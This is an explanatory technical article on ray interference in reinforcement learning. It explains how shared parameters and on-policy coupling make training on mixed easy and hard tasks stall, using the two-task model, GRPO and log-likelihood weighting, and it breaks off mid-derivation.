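# Ray interference in reinforcement learning: why training favours tasks already being solved and stalls on hard ones

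## Learning many tasks with one set of parameters

Ray interference is an explanation for a pattern in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning where a system improves by trial and error. A system that practises several tasks at once often masters them one after another, with long plateaus in between where its total score may barely rise. In *Ray Interference* (2019), Schaul, Borsa and two colleagues at DeepMind traced this pattern to two ordinary properties that do much more harm in combination than separately. The tasks share parameters but require conflicting changes to them, and the system learns most slowly on the tasks it does worst. The name comes from one of the paper's diagrams, in which the paths of learning fan out in a shape a bit like a ray fish. It is unrelated to Ray, a software library for spreading computations over many machines, which people also use for reinforcement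 learning.

The 2019 analysis relies mostly on very small artificial problems. Interest in it returned with language models, when *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) blamed ray interference after a model trained on a mix of easy and hard mathematics problems failed to make progress on the hard ones. Two more ordinary explanations would produce much the same training curve, and telling the explanations apart takes some knowledge of how the training works.

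### How a policy learns from its own attempts

A policy is a rule that gives a probability for every possible action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as a first example. The situation is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy switches the heater almost at random. Over many attempts, training shifts probability towards the actions that earned reward.

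For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole response. A single sampled response is called a rollout. The model is the policy, because its parameters (the network's adjustable numbers, often billions of them) determine the probability of every response.

Policy gradient methods adjust those parameters directly. Write $\theta$ for the parameters, $\pi_\theta(y)$ for the probability that the policy produces rollout $y$, $r(y)$ for the reward of that rollout, and $J(\theta)$ for the average reward. The direction that raises average reward fastest is then

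$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make rollout $y$ more likely. The factor in front, the advantage, sets how far to move and whether to go in that direction or the opposite one, depending on whether the reward was above or below the baseline $b$. The baseline is usually some average of rewards, and subtracting it makes the estimate less noisy without changing the direction on average. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over rollouts sampled from the policy. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this family, samples some rollouts, computes the average and takes a small step.

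The subscript under the $\mathbb{E}$ indicates that training is on-policy, meaning that the rollouts come from the same policy that is learning from them. If the policy finds a correct solution once in a thousand tries, correct solutions make up a thousandth of its training data on that problem. In supervised learning, by contrast, the training data include the right answer however badly the model performs. Schaul and colleagues call the on-policy link between current performance and speed of learning "coupling". In practice, according to Lambert, trainers commonly take one to four steps on each batch before sampling again, so the data can lag slightly behind the policy, but the coupling remains.

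### Transfer and interference

Suppose the policy has several tasks, with average rewards $J_1, J_2$ and so on, and training maximises their sum. If every task had its own parameters, progress on one could not touch the others. A neural network shares nearly all its parameters across tasks, so a step that improves task 1 also moves task 2. For a small step of size $\eta$ along task 1's gradient, the change in task 2 is roughly

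$$\eta\,\langle\nabla J_1,\nabla J_2\rangle$$

where the angle brackets denote the inner product of the two gradients. If the gradients point in broadly the same direction the product is positive, and practice on task 1 helps task 2. That is positive transfer. If they point in conflicting directions, practice on task 1 makes task 2 worse, which is interference. Schaul and colleagues measure it with the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which runs from −1 (complete conflict) through 0 (no effect either way) to 1.

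Suppose a model trains on quick arithmetic and competition geometry, and that short responses work better for arithmetic and long ones for geometry. If a parameter controls response length in both tasks, their gradients will push it in opposite directions. Which task gets worse depends on the sizes of the gradients as well as the angle between them, because a task with a small gradient can get worse when a conflicting task has a large one.

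When tasks share parameters, training on one can improve performance on others. The reinforcement learning stage in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used only questions related to two English-language mathematics sets, GSM8K and MATH, yet accuracy rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on the Chinese set CMATH and from 73.2% to 79.6% on another Chinese set. Qu and colleagues point out that sharing can also slow learning when problems have little in common or when the model is far better at some than at others.

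### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for training a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. Earlier methods mostly relied on a second model trained to predict human preferences, which RLVR replaces with a checker. For "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?", one of Lambert's examples, the checker extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with 77. For a programming task, it runs tests on the code.

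A common algorithm for RLVR is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which comes from *DeepSeekMath*. One round goes as follows.

1. The trainer picks a batch of problems, and the policy samples a group of rollouts for each. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per problem; eight is also common.
2. The checker gives each rollout a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The trainer turns rewards into advantages by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread.
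4. The update makes the tokens (word fragments) of rollouts with positive advantage more likely and those of the rest less likely, with a limit on how far one step can move the policy. The changed policy then samples the next batch.

In a group of eight rollouts with two correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The policy update therefore pushes to make the two correct rollouts more likely and the six wrong ones less likely.

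If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average of 0, so all eight advantages are 0 and the problem contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when all eight succeed, because every reward again equals the average. Dividing by a spread of zero would be undefined, so programs add a tiny constant to the spread or skip the group. Some versions of GRPO also add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which can still change the parameters but carries no information about how to solve the problem.

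A group of rollouts gives no signal when all of them succeed or all of them fail. If $p$ is the chance that one rollout succeeds and $G$ is the group size, this happens with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, that is under 1% at $p=0.5$ but 92% at $p=0.01$. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, logged 800 groups of four from one run on grade-school mathematics and found that 69% gave no signal, with about 55% all wrong and 14.5% all right. After 200 steps of ordinary group-averaged training, accuracy was 28.4% with groups of four and 81.7% with groups of eight.

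Developers often respond by choosing problems that the model solves on some attempts and fails on others. Lambert describes the common practice of keeping only problems that the starting model solves 20–80% of the time. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) treats this selection as part of the learning algorithm, and its recipe picks hard problems that the model can still sometimes solve. Selecting problems this way saves computation, but it may keep the problems a model most needs to learn out of training altogether.

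### Solve rate and pass@k

The chance $p$ that one rollout solves a given problem is the problem's solve rate. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ independent rollouts solves it:

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is 2%, its pass@8 is 15%, its pass@32 is 48% and its pass@128 is 92%. So a model with the same parameters can look hopeless at a problem on one measure and fairly competent on another.

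Averaging over problems can also hide losses on the hard ones. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, for an average of 26%. After some training, the rates are 90% and 0.5%. The average has risen to about 45%, so the training reward has improved, but pass@32 on the second problem has fallen from 48% to 15%.

Whether a problem is "hard" depends on the starting model, and researchers use different thresholds. Qu and colleagues put a problem in their hard set only if the starting model failed all 128 attempts. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, count any problem with an initial solve rate below 10% as hard. A problem with a 2% solve rate meets the looser standard but has less than a 10% chance of meeting the stricter one. Even 128 failures do not establish a solve rate of zero, since a model that solves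 a problem 1% of the time has about a 28% chance of failing all 128 attempts.

### Why do hard problems stay unsolved?

In a typical RLVR run, training reward rises while many hard problems stay unsolved. Part of the difficulty exists before training starts. Qu and colleagues sampled 32 rollouts per problem from a 4-billion-parameter model on a standard set of mathematics problems, and fewer than half of the problems yielded even one correct answer. Training alone does little to fix this. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) reports that 1–4% of hard problems became solvable during training with earlier methods, and up to 18.9% with a method that rewrites the problems in other forms.

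Chen and colleagues trained three small models with GRPO, three times each, and sorted the initially hard problems by outcome. They called a problem "learned" if the policy improved on it during training, and "rewarded but unlearned" if the policy found at least one correct rollout during training but still had a solve rate below 10% at the end.

| Model | Learned in all three runs | Rewarded but unlearned in all three runs | No correct rollout in at least one run |
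|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |

Results for the remaining 9–22% varied from run to run. A large share of hard problems never produced a learning signal. Another large share did, but the model still failed to learn them. Because of the cut-off, this second group also includes problems on which the model was slowly improving, such as one that rose from 1% to 8%.

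Three causes could produce this pattern. One can distinguish them by removing the easy problems and keeping everything else the same, including the number of rollouts on each hard problem and each hard problem's weight in the update. In 2019, Schaul and colleagues suggested the related test of training a separate network for each task on the same fixed data.

The simplest candidate explanation for stalling on a hard problem is missing signal. When no rollout on the problem succeeds, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. If this is the only cause, removing the easy problems won't help, because the hard problem's contribution will still be zero. It might even hurt, since the easy problems may have been teaching skills that would eventually have produced a first success. More rollouts per hard problem, or hints, should help.

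Hard problems may instead provide a learning signal only rarely. At a solve rate of 1%, about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one success and so provide a signal, while at 50% nearly all groups do. Learning is then coupled to performance, but the problems do not interfere with one another. The total score would rise as the easy problems improved, flatten, and rise again much later, which on a graph looks just like a plateau from ray interference. Removing the easy problems would eliminate the early rise but leave the hard problems' learning curve unchanged.

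Under active interference, by contrast, steps that improve the easy problems also lower the solve rates of hard ones. The model should then learn the hard problems faster once the easy ones are removed, given the same number of hard rollouts. In the mixed run, solve rates on hard problems should also fall at times by more than chance would explain. Ray interference, as the 2019 paper defines it, requires both this conflict and coupling. Learning the easy task lowers performance on the hard one, which then recovers slowly because it starts so low.

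The causes can make each other worse. If interference lowers a problem's solve rate from 1% to 0.1%, the share of eight-rollout groups with any success falls from about 8% to 0.8%, and a problem that was being learned slowly now provides practically no signal.

Dilution also complicates the test. If the total number of rollouts is fixed, each rollout on an easy problem leaves one fewer for the hard problems. If the update averages over the batch, doubling the batch with easy problems halves the weight of each hard one. The model will then learn the hard problems more slowly in the mixture even if no gradients conflict. Removing the easy problems and reassigning their rollouts to the hard ones would therefore speed up learning on the hard problems through dilution alone. A speed-up is evidence of interference only if the hard problems had the same number of rollouts and the same weight in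 both runs.

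## The two-task model solved exactly

Ray interference appears even in a system with two tasks, two possible actions and three adjustable numbers. Schaul and colleagues chose this system because a pair of equations determines its learning curve. It has no long chains of actions or random rewards, and the exact version has no sampling noise because every update uses the true average gradient. A stall can therefore only come from the conflict between the tasks, the coupling between performance and speed of learning, or both.

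### Two tasks and a shared bias

In each round, the policy receives one of two inputs, or contexts, and picks one of two actions. It earns 1 if the action matches the context and 0 otherwise, and its action does not affect which context comes next. Task 1 is to pick action 1 in context 1, and task 2 is to pick action 2 in context 2. Because the reward is always 1 or 0, the average rewards $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the solve rates of the two tasks.

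A softmax policy gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. With two actions only the difference between the scores matters, and the softmax reduces to the logistic function $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. Here $u$ is the log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. Log-odds of 0 mean a solve rate of 50%, −2.2 means 10% and +4.6 means 99%. The two solve rates are

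$$J_1=\sigma(\theta_1+\theta_3),\qquad J_2=\sigma(\theta_2-\theta_3)$$

The parameter $\theta_1$ matters only in context 1, and $\theta_2$ only in context 2. The third parameter, the bias, is a preference for action 1 in both contexts. Raising it increases the log-odds of the correct action in task 1 and decreases them by the same amount in task 2.

The policy can still master both tasks despite this conflict. With $\theta_1=\theta_2=5$ and $\theta_3=0$, both solve rates are 99.3%. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) describes a worse conflict, in which a single parameter sets the probability of one action in two situations. The action earns +10 in one situation and −100 in the other, so the best policy never takes it and permanently gives up the +10. In the 2019 model, by contrast, any harm that one task does to the other is temporary, though it can last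 a long time.

The slope of the logistic function is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, so the gradients with respect to $(\theta_1,\theta_2,\theta_3)$ are

$$\nabla J_1=J_1(1-J_1)\,(1,\,0,\,1),\qquad \nabla J_2=J_2(1-J_2)\,(0,\,1,\,-1)$$

The factor $J(1-J)$ in front is the coupling. Under REINFORCE without a baseline, only successful attempts change the parameters, and they make up a fraction $J$ of all attempts. Each success also changes the parameters less as the policy approaches perfection, which accounts for the factor $1-J$. The product is 0.25 at a solve rate of 50% but only 0.0099 at 1%, so the gradient is about 25 times smaller at 1% than at 50%. Subtracting a baseline would not change the average gradient.

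The vectors contain the conflict. Each task has one private parameter and one shared parameter, with equal weight on both, and the two tasks push the shared one in opposite directions. The inner product of the gradients is $-J_1(1-J_1)J_2(1-J_2)$. Their lengths are $\sqrt2\,J_1(1-J_1)$ and $\sqrt2\,J_2(1-J_2)$, so the cosine of the angle between them is

$$\frac{-J_1(1-J_1)\,J_2(1-J_2)}{\sqrt2\,J_1(1-J_1)\cdot\sqrt2\,J_2(1-J_2)}=-\frac12$$

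The solve rates cancel. The tasks conflict to the same degree at every stage of training, from the first step to the last.

### The weaker task gets worse

Training follows the sum of the two gradients. For very small steps, the rate at which a solve rate changes is the inner product of its own gradient with that sum. For task 1 this is the squared length of $\nabla J_1$ plus the inner product of the two gradients. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ stand for the slopes $J_1(1-J_1)$ and $J_2(1-J_2)$, the two rates are

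$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt}=2g_1^2-g_1g_2$$

$$\frac{dJ_2}{dt}=2g_2^2-g_1g_2$$

Time $t$ is the number of training steps multiplied by the step size. In each equation, the first term is what the task gains from its own gradient, and the second is what it loses to the other task. Task 1's rate factors into $g_1(2g_1-g_2)$, so task 1 gets worse whenever $g_2$ is more than twice $g_1$.

Suppose the policy solves task 1 10% of the time and task 2 30% of the time. Then $g_1=0.09$ and $g_2=0.21$, which gives

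$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt}=0.09\,(0.18-0.21)=-0.0027,\qquad \frac{dJ_2}{dt}=0.21\,(0.42-0.09)=+0.0693$$

The total still rises, at a rate of 0.0666, which hides task 1's decline. The equations are symmetric, so neither task is inherently harder. Task 1 declines only because it started lower.

Dropping the shared bias removes the second term from both equations. Each solve rate then changes at the square of its own $g$, which is +0.0081 for task 1 and +0.0441 for task 2. Task 2 still learns more than five times as fast, because the coupling remains, but both tasks improve. (This version also leaves each task with one parameter instead of two. Giving each task a private bias of its own would double both rates and change nothing else.)

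Supervised learning removes the coupling but not the conflict. The learner sees the right action in each context and maximises $\log J_1+\log J_2$. Taking the logarithm divides each task's gradient by its solve rate, so the factor $J(1-J)$ becomes $1-J$, and the task with the lower solve rate now has the larger gradient. The cosine between the two gradients is still −1/2. $J_1$ now changes at the rate $J_1(1-J_1)(1-2J_1+J_2)$, and swapping the indices gives the rate for $J_2$.

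| Learner | Task 1, now at 10% | Task 2, now at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy, shared bias | −0.0027 | +0.0693 |
| On-policy, no sharing | +0.0081 | +0.0441 |
| Supervised, shared bias | +0.099 | +0.105 |

The sign and the ratio within each row matter, but the size of the numbers in the last row means little, since changing the step size would rescale them. Under supervised learning, the two tasks improve at almost the same speed.

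Interference still does harm under supervised learning, but it harms the stronger task. With task 1 at 10% and task 2 at 90%, the supervised rates are +0.153 and −0.063, so the weak task gains more than twice as much as the strong one loses. On-policy learning at the same point improves both tasks, but at a rate of only 0.0081 each.

### Saddle points and winner-take-all regions

The two solve rates describe the state of training, so it can be plotted as a point in a square, with $J_1$ on the horizontal axis and $J_2$ on the vertical axis. Learning stops completely only at the four corners, where both slopes are zero. The corner (0, 0), where the policy fails at both tasks, is unstable, so even the slightest chance of success leads away from it. The corner (1, 1) is the optimum, and nearby paths lead to it. The other two corners, (0, 1) and (1, 0), are saddle points. A path can approach one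 of them along one edge of the square and leave along another, moving very slowly near the corner.

The total solve rate rises at $2(g_1^2-g_1g_2+g_2^2)$, which is positive everywhere except at the corners, and any run that starts with some chance of success on both tasks ends at the optimum rather than at a saddle point. Runs differ in how close they pass to a saddle point on the way.

That depends largely on the region where training starts. A winner-take-all region is a set of points where following the total gradient improves one task and no other. In this model the boundaries are the curves where one of the two rates is zero:

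$$2J_1(1-J_1)=J_2(1-J_2)\qquad\text{and}\qquad J_1(1-J_1)=2J_2(1-J_2)$$

Beyond the first curve only task 2 improves, and beyond the second only task 1 does. The point (10%, 30%) lies beyond the first. Near the origin, where $1-J$ is close to 1, the curves are almost straight lines, and if one solve rate is more than double the other, the lower one falls. Each region covers 26.6 of the 90 degrees available, so if all directions from the origin are equally likely, 59% of starting points lie in one of the two regions. Schaul and colleagues add that this understates the risk, because runs that start outside these regions can also end up at a plateau.

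A plateau, in their definition, is a point where the learning curve of the total stops flattening and begins to steepen again. Its flatness is the speed of learning at that point, so a smaller number means a worse plateau. In this model the change of curvature always happens on the diagonal $J_1+J_2=1$, where the two slopes are equal. The speed there is

$$2J_1^2(1-J_1)^2$$

In the middle of the diagonal, at (50%, 50%), the formula gives a speed of 0.125, the highest in a balanced run. Plateaus occur only on the outer parts of the line, where one solve rate is below about 37% and the other above 63%. The speed is about 0.0002 at (1%, 99%) and about 0.000002 at (0.1%, 99.9%), so each tenfold drop in the weaker task's solve rate makes learning about a hundred times slower.

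### Following two runs from start to finish

Solving the equations forward from (10%, 30%) gives a fairly mild case of interference. Task 1 declines to about 6.6% while task 2 climbs to 86%. Task 1 then starts to recover, because task 2 is now so good that its slope has shrunk. The total rises most slowly near (8%, 92%), at about 0.011, a sixth of its initial speed. The roles then reverse, with task 2 peaking at about 93% and slipping to 90% by the time task 1 reaches 70%, before both approach 100%.

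A lower and more lopsided start is much worse. Suppose the policy solves task 1 in 1% of attempts and task 2 in 10%. While $g_1$ is small compared with $g_2$, the log-odds of task 1 fall by about half a unit for each unit that task 2 gains. Getting task 2 from 10% to 99% takes 6.8 units of log-odds, so task 1 loses a little over 3, and its solve rate drops from 1% to about 0.04%. It drops further, to about 0.01%, by the time the run crosses the diagonal, where the total rises at a rate of roughly $2 \times 10^{-8}$.

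Near the corner, a run takes about $4/(3j)$ units of time to get past the plateau, where $j$ is the weaker solve rate on the diagonal. For this run, that is about 13,000 units. Without the shared bias, task 1 would have gone from 1% to 50% in about 110 units.

Sharing and coupling together do much more harm than either alone, because the strong task first pushes the weak task's performance down to a level where the coupling is far more severe. Without sharing, the weak task learns slowly but never falls below its starting point, which limits how slow learning can get. Under supervised learning, a similar push would do little harm, because a task at 0.01% has a gradient just as large as a task at 1%, and its log-odds recover at a steady pace.

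In the exact model, the gradient on the weak task is tiny but never zero. With real sampling, a solve rate this low would leave almost every group of rollouts without a success, and a researcher who looked only at that stage of the run would conclude that the problem was a missing training signal.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

Schaul and colleagues also ran the model with random samples, using one attempt per context for each update. Each run started with a total of 0.2, an average of 10% per task, and ended when the total came within 0.1 of the maximum or after 100,000 samples. They recorded the slowest progress in each run, excluding the slow stretches at the beginning and near the optimum.

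Among on-policy runs with the shared bias, 20% passed through a plateau of flatness 10⁻⁵ or less, which on the diagonal corresponds to a solve rate of about 0.2% on the weaker task. With exact gradients and the same starting total, half of the runs met a plateau flat enough to make training take about ten times as long as in a balanced run. Under the exact equations, a run that starts with equal solve rates on the two tasks keeps them equal and meets no plateau.

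The researchers then removed one factor at a time. To remove interference, they trained a separate network for each context or dropped the shared bias. To remove coupling, they switched to supervised learning or let a uniformly random policy choose the actions. A random policy picks the right one of two actions half the time, so the frequency of successes no longer depends on the learner's solve rate. Each change eliminated the very flat plateaus.

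These ablations are the strongest part of the 2019 case. With the tasks, starting levels and conflict between gradients unchanged, learning was smooth once the data no longer depended on the policy. Dependence on the policy also did little damage when the tasks didn't share a parameter. There is also a proof that the supervised version has no saddle points, and no points where progress slows and then picks up again, because its objective curves downwards everywhere.

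Schaul and colleagues describe few plateaus when the tasks have separate parameters, and none in supervised learning. Two unconnected tasks that start at 0.1% and 19% will still produce a plateau, but only because one of them starts so low. With the shared bias, a run can start at a moderate level on both tasks, and training can then push one of them low enough to cause a plateau.

Replacing the three-parameter policy with deeper or wider neural networks did not change the results qualitatively. Adding more actions while keeping two contexts made learning easier for a given starting level. The extra actions were wrong in both contexts, so both tasks required learning to avoid them, and this positive transfer offset part of the conflict.

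### Each plateau lasts longer than the one before

With more than two contexts, the equations no longer give a simple picture, so the researchers relied on simulation. They gave each of eight contexts its own correct action, so that every task conflicted with every other through the biases. The policy typically learned about three tasks before the first plateau, which suggests that training did not start in a winner-take-all region. After that, most learning curves looked like staircases, with the policy learning one task at a time and stalling before the next. The length of the stalls seemed to grow exponentially from one stage to the next.

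Schaul and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that learning each task slightly reduces performance on the tasks not yet learned, so the last tasks have fallen far below their starting level by the time the agent begins to learn them. The two-task equations support this directly, since a lower solve rate on the weak task makes the plateau flatter.

Their other explanation is that a step that improves the eighth task may damage some of the first seven. The policy then has something to relearn on those tasks, and because it is still good at them, their gradients are large and the next steps mostly repair the damage. The only part of each change that lasts is the part that doesn't affect the seven earlier tasks. The more tasks the policy has mastered, the fewer directions it can move in without affecting them, and noise in the updates makes those directions harder to find.

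The paper does not separate the two explanations, and both may operate at once. If early suppression is the main cause, the eighth task should be far below its starting level when the last stall begins, then climb slowly but steadily. If the tug-of-war is the main cause, that task should repeatedly improve and worsen, with small dips in the other seven tasks alongside. The explanations also suggest different remedies, since protecting weak tasks early in training would help with suppression but would not free up directions later.

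### Stalls without any conflict

Coupling alone, without interference, can make a policy neglect a task for a long time. *Planning to Learn* (Osband, 2026) analyses two examples that share nothing, so a step on one doesn't affect the other. The exact policy gradient again weights each example by $p(1-p)$. Suppose one example has a success probability of 95.3% and the other 0.25%, and training can add a total of 6 units of log-odds across the two. The best allocation puts all 6 units into the hard example, raising it to 50%. The policy gradient instead takes the easy example to 99.75% and the hard one to only 4.7%, capturing 18% of the available gain.

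A small update on the easy example raises accuracy more at that moment than one on the hard example, so following the gradient would be the right choice if training were about to end. Repeating that choice is a mistake when much of the training budget remains. The two examples do not interfere with each other, and accuracy on the hard one never falls, but a researcher who saw only the final scores might well suspect ray interference.

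Osband also used both kinds of gradient to train a standard image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The average probability of the correct label reached 62% with supervised learning and 4.2% with the exact policy gradient. Exploration cannot explain the difference, because the calculation used the known labels and sampled no answers. Interference might explain some of it, since the photographs share a network, but so might the learning rate, which was the same for both methods and may have suited one better. The two-example calculation is therefore clearer evidence that coupling alone is enough to cause neglect.

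Collecting more data would not fix this kind of neglect. In *Delightful Policy Gradient*, Osband (2026) simulated 100 independent choices with ten options each, using exact gradients and therefore no sampling noise. The ordinary policy gradient still learned more slowly than a variant that gave more weight to choices with low success rates, so the difference came from how each method weighted the choices.

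Training can also stall on a single task if the second-best action is nearly as good as the best. In an example from Mei and Osband, three actions give rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts by choosing them 1%, 5% and 94% of the time. Each action's score grows in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the current average reward. The second-best action starts with a large advantage and is five times as likely as the best one, so it dominates first. By then the best action is rare and has only a small advantage, so its score grows slowly, and the policy gradient needs more than 7,000 steps to move on. In *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) had proved more generally that maximising an average reward through a softmax makes progress depend heavily on the starting point, an effect they called a "gravity well".

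Plateaus also occur outside reinforcement learning. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) traces work on staged learning in supervised networks back to 1995. Even a two-layer linear network, if it starts with very small weights, learns the components of its target one after another, with a plateau near a saddle point before each. According to *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026), these plateaus lengthen only logarithmically as the initial weights shrink, so each thousandfold reduction in the weights adds the same amount of time. In the on-policy model with a shared bias, by contrast, a thousandfold drop in the weaker solve rate makes the plateau a thousand times longer. This contrast holds for two-layer networks but not for all supervised learning, because in deeper linear networks the first plateau also lengthens as a power law as the initial weights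 shrink.

A staircase-shaped learning curve is therefore weak evidence for ray interference unless some solve rates also fall along the way.

### From the toy to larger models

The model proves that two common conditions are enough to cause very long plateaus, even when gradients are exact, samples are unlimited and a perfect solution is reachable. This 2019 result shows that a learner with all those advantages does not necessarily improve on every task together.

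The two-task model cannot show how often this happens elsewhere, because the conflict is built in. The bias favours one action over the other, but each context needs a different action, so the cosine between the tasks' gradients is −1/2 throughout every run. In a large network, the cosine between two tasks' gradients can take any value and can change during training. If the cosine in the two-task model were −0.1 with everything else unchanged, the winner-take-all regions near the origin would cover 13% of directions instead of 59%. If it were positive, they would vanish.

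The model also doesn't explain why a task might be hard. Its two tasks are symmetric, so "hard" only means "behind at the start", and training on one doesn't help with the other. In mathematics, however, a solution to a hard problem often contains the steps of easier ones. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes language models trained to multiply numbers of different lengths. The models learned short multiplications first, which then helped with longer ones. These models also had long plateaus, but those occurred when the training set skipped intermediate lengths, and the two-task model has no equivalent of such a gap.

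The coupling in the two-task model carries over to larger models more reliably than the conflict does. Osband points out that, for any problem with a right-or-wrong reward, the gradient of the solve rate $p$ equals $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the log-odds. This identity holds for a policy of any size, including a language model with billions of parameters. On-policy training on the plain average reward therefore produces this kind of coupling, although changing the objective or the weighting of problems can alter its strength. The conflict is not guaranteed. When Qu and colleagues attribute a language model's stall on hard problems to ray interference, they assume that the gradients of easy and hard problems oppose each other, which only measurements on the model itself can establish.

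## How the update rule sets the strength of the effect

In the two-task model, the policy learns a weak task slowly because the task's gradient contains the factor $J(1-J)$. That factor appears when a policy maximises its average reward, but the algorithms used to train language models often maximise a slightly different objective. This changes how weak a task has to be before training lowers performance on it, and how long that performance then takes to recover.

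### When a saddle point exists

Schaul and colleagues extended their argument to any set of tasks whose gradients have the form

$$\nabla J_k(\theta)=f_k(J_k)\,v_k(\theta)$$

Here $v_k$ is a direction in parameter space and $f_k$ is a number that depends only on how well the policy does task $k$. $f_k$ is positive at intermediate performance and zero once the policy has mastered the task, since there is nothing left to learn. If $f_1(0)=0$, all the gradients also vanish wherever performance on task 1 is zero and every other task is mastered, and such a point is a saddle. In the two-task model, $f(J)$ is $J(1-J)$ for on-policy learning and $1-J$ for supervised learning, so only the on-policy learner has such a saddle.

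If $f_1$ is smooth, the same condition also produces a plateau near the saddle (under some further technical assumptions). Progress slows on the way in, as the other task runs out of gradient, and picks up on the way out, as $f_1$ grows from zero. Whether runs end up there depends on the cosine $\rho$ between the two gradients. Task 1 gets worse whenever

$$f_1(J_1)\,\|v_1\|<-\rho\,f_2(J_2)\,\|v_2\|$$

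If $\rho$ is positive or zero, this never happens. If $\rho$ is even slightly negative, the left side approaches zero as $J_1$ does, so a weak enough task always gets worse while the other is learning. When the conflict is milder, the task has to be weaker before this happens. The number of saddle points grows exponentially with the number of tasks. With eight tasks of this kind, there are 254 combinations in which the policy has mastered some and is at zero on the rest.

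### The coupling function for language models

The gradient of a problem with a right-or-wrong reward can take the same form. Let $\nabla_S$ be the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$ over successful rollouts and $\nabla_F$ the average over failed ones. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, use two facts. Only successes earn reward, so $\nabla p=p\nabla_S$. And the average over all rollouts is zero, because the probabilities always sum to one, so $p\nabla_S=-(1-p)\nabla_F$. Together these give

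$$\nabla p=p(1-p)\,(\nabla_S-\nabla_F)$$

The difference in brackets is the direction that separates right attempts from wrong ones. (It equals the gradient of the log-odds, so this is Osband's identity in another form.) An algorithm can also multiply each problem's gradient by a weight $c(p)$. The problem then contributes $g(p)(\nabla_S-\nabla_F)$ to the update, where

$$g(p)=c(p)\,p(1-p)$$

This $g$ is the coupling function. It generalises the slopes $g_1$ and $g_2$ of the two-task model, which are the case $c=1$.

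GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which for right-or-wrong rewards is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so its coupling function is also $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A third choice is $c=1/p$, which maximises the average of $\log p$, the usual objective of supervised learning, instead of the average of $p$. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) introduces MaxRL, an algorithm built around this objective. MaxRL's coupling function is $1-p$, the same as in the supervised version of the two-task model.

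Suppose task 1 is at 1% and task 2 is at 30%. Suppose also that the two directions are equally long and the cosine between them is −1/2, as in that model. Task 1 then gets worse if $g_1$ is less than half of $g_2$.

| Objective | Weight $c(p)$ | Coupling $g(p)$ | $g_1$ at 1% | Half of $g_2$ at 30% | Task 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | $1$ | $p(1-p)$ | 0.0099 | 0.105 | falls |
| GRPO | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 0.0995 | 0.229 | falls |
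| Log-likelihood | $1/p$ | $1-p$ | 0.99 | 0.35 | rises |

GRPO weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. With task 2 at 30%, the average-reward objective pushes task 1 down whenever task 1 is below about 12%, while GRPO does so only below about 5.6%. Near the origin, the winner-take-all regions cover 59% of directions under the average-reward objective and 31% under GRPO. The log-likelihood objective has no such regions near the origin, because the weaker task always has the larger $g$.

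The objectives differ even more in how quickly a suppressed task recovers. Suppose the policy has finished task 2 and only has to raise task 1 to 50%. Starting from 0.01% instead of 1% takes about 93 times as long under the average-reward objective, 10 times as long under GRPO and less than twice as long under log-likelihood.

Log-likelihood weighting protects a weak task from one stronger task, but a training set may contain many easy problems for each hard one. If three tasks at 30% all interfere with task 1 in the same way, their combined effect lowers it even under this objective. The decline is much less lasting, though, because the weak task keeps a large gradient and starts to recover as soon as the easy tasks are nearly solved.

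### Small groups bring the coupling back

The weights described so far depend on the exact value of $p$. In practice, the trainer has only a group of rollouts, and when none of them succeeds, there is no successful rollout to weight by $1/p$.

Tajwar and colleagues worked out exactly what a finite group can achieve. They start from the series

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

Since $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ attempts all fail, maximising $\log p$ means maximising pass@1, plus half of pass@2, plus a third of pass@3, and so on. Their basic estimator averages $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over the successful rollouts in a group and contributes nothing if there are none. They proved that with $N$ rollouts this follows, on average, the gradient of the first $N$ terms of the series. Average-reward training uses only the first. The coupling function with $N$ terms is

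$$g(p)=\big(1-(1-p)^N\big)(1-p)$$

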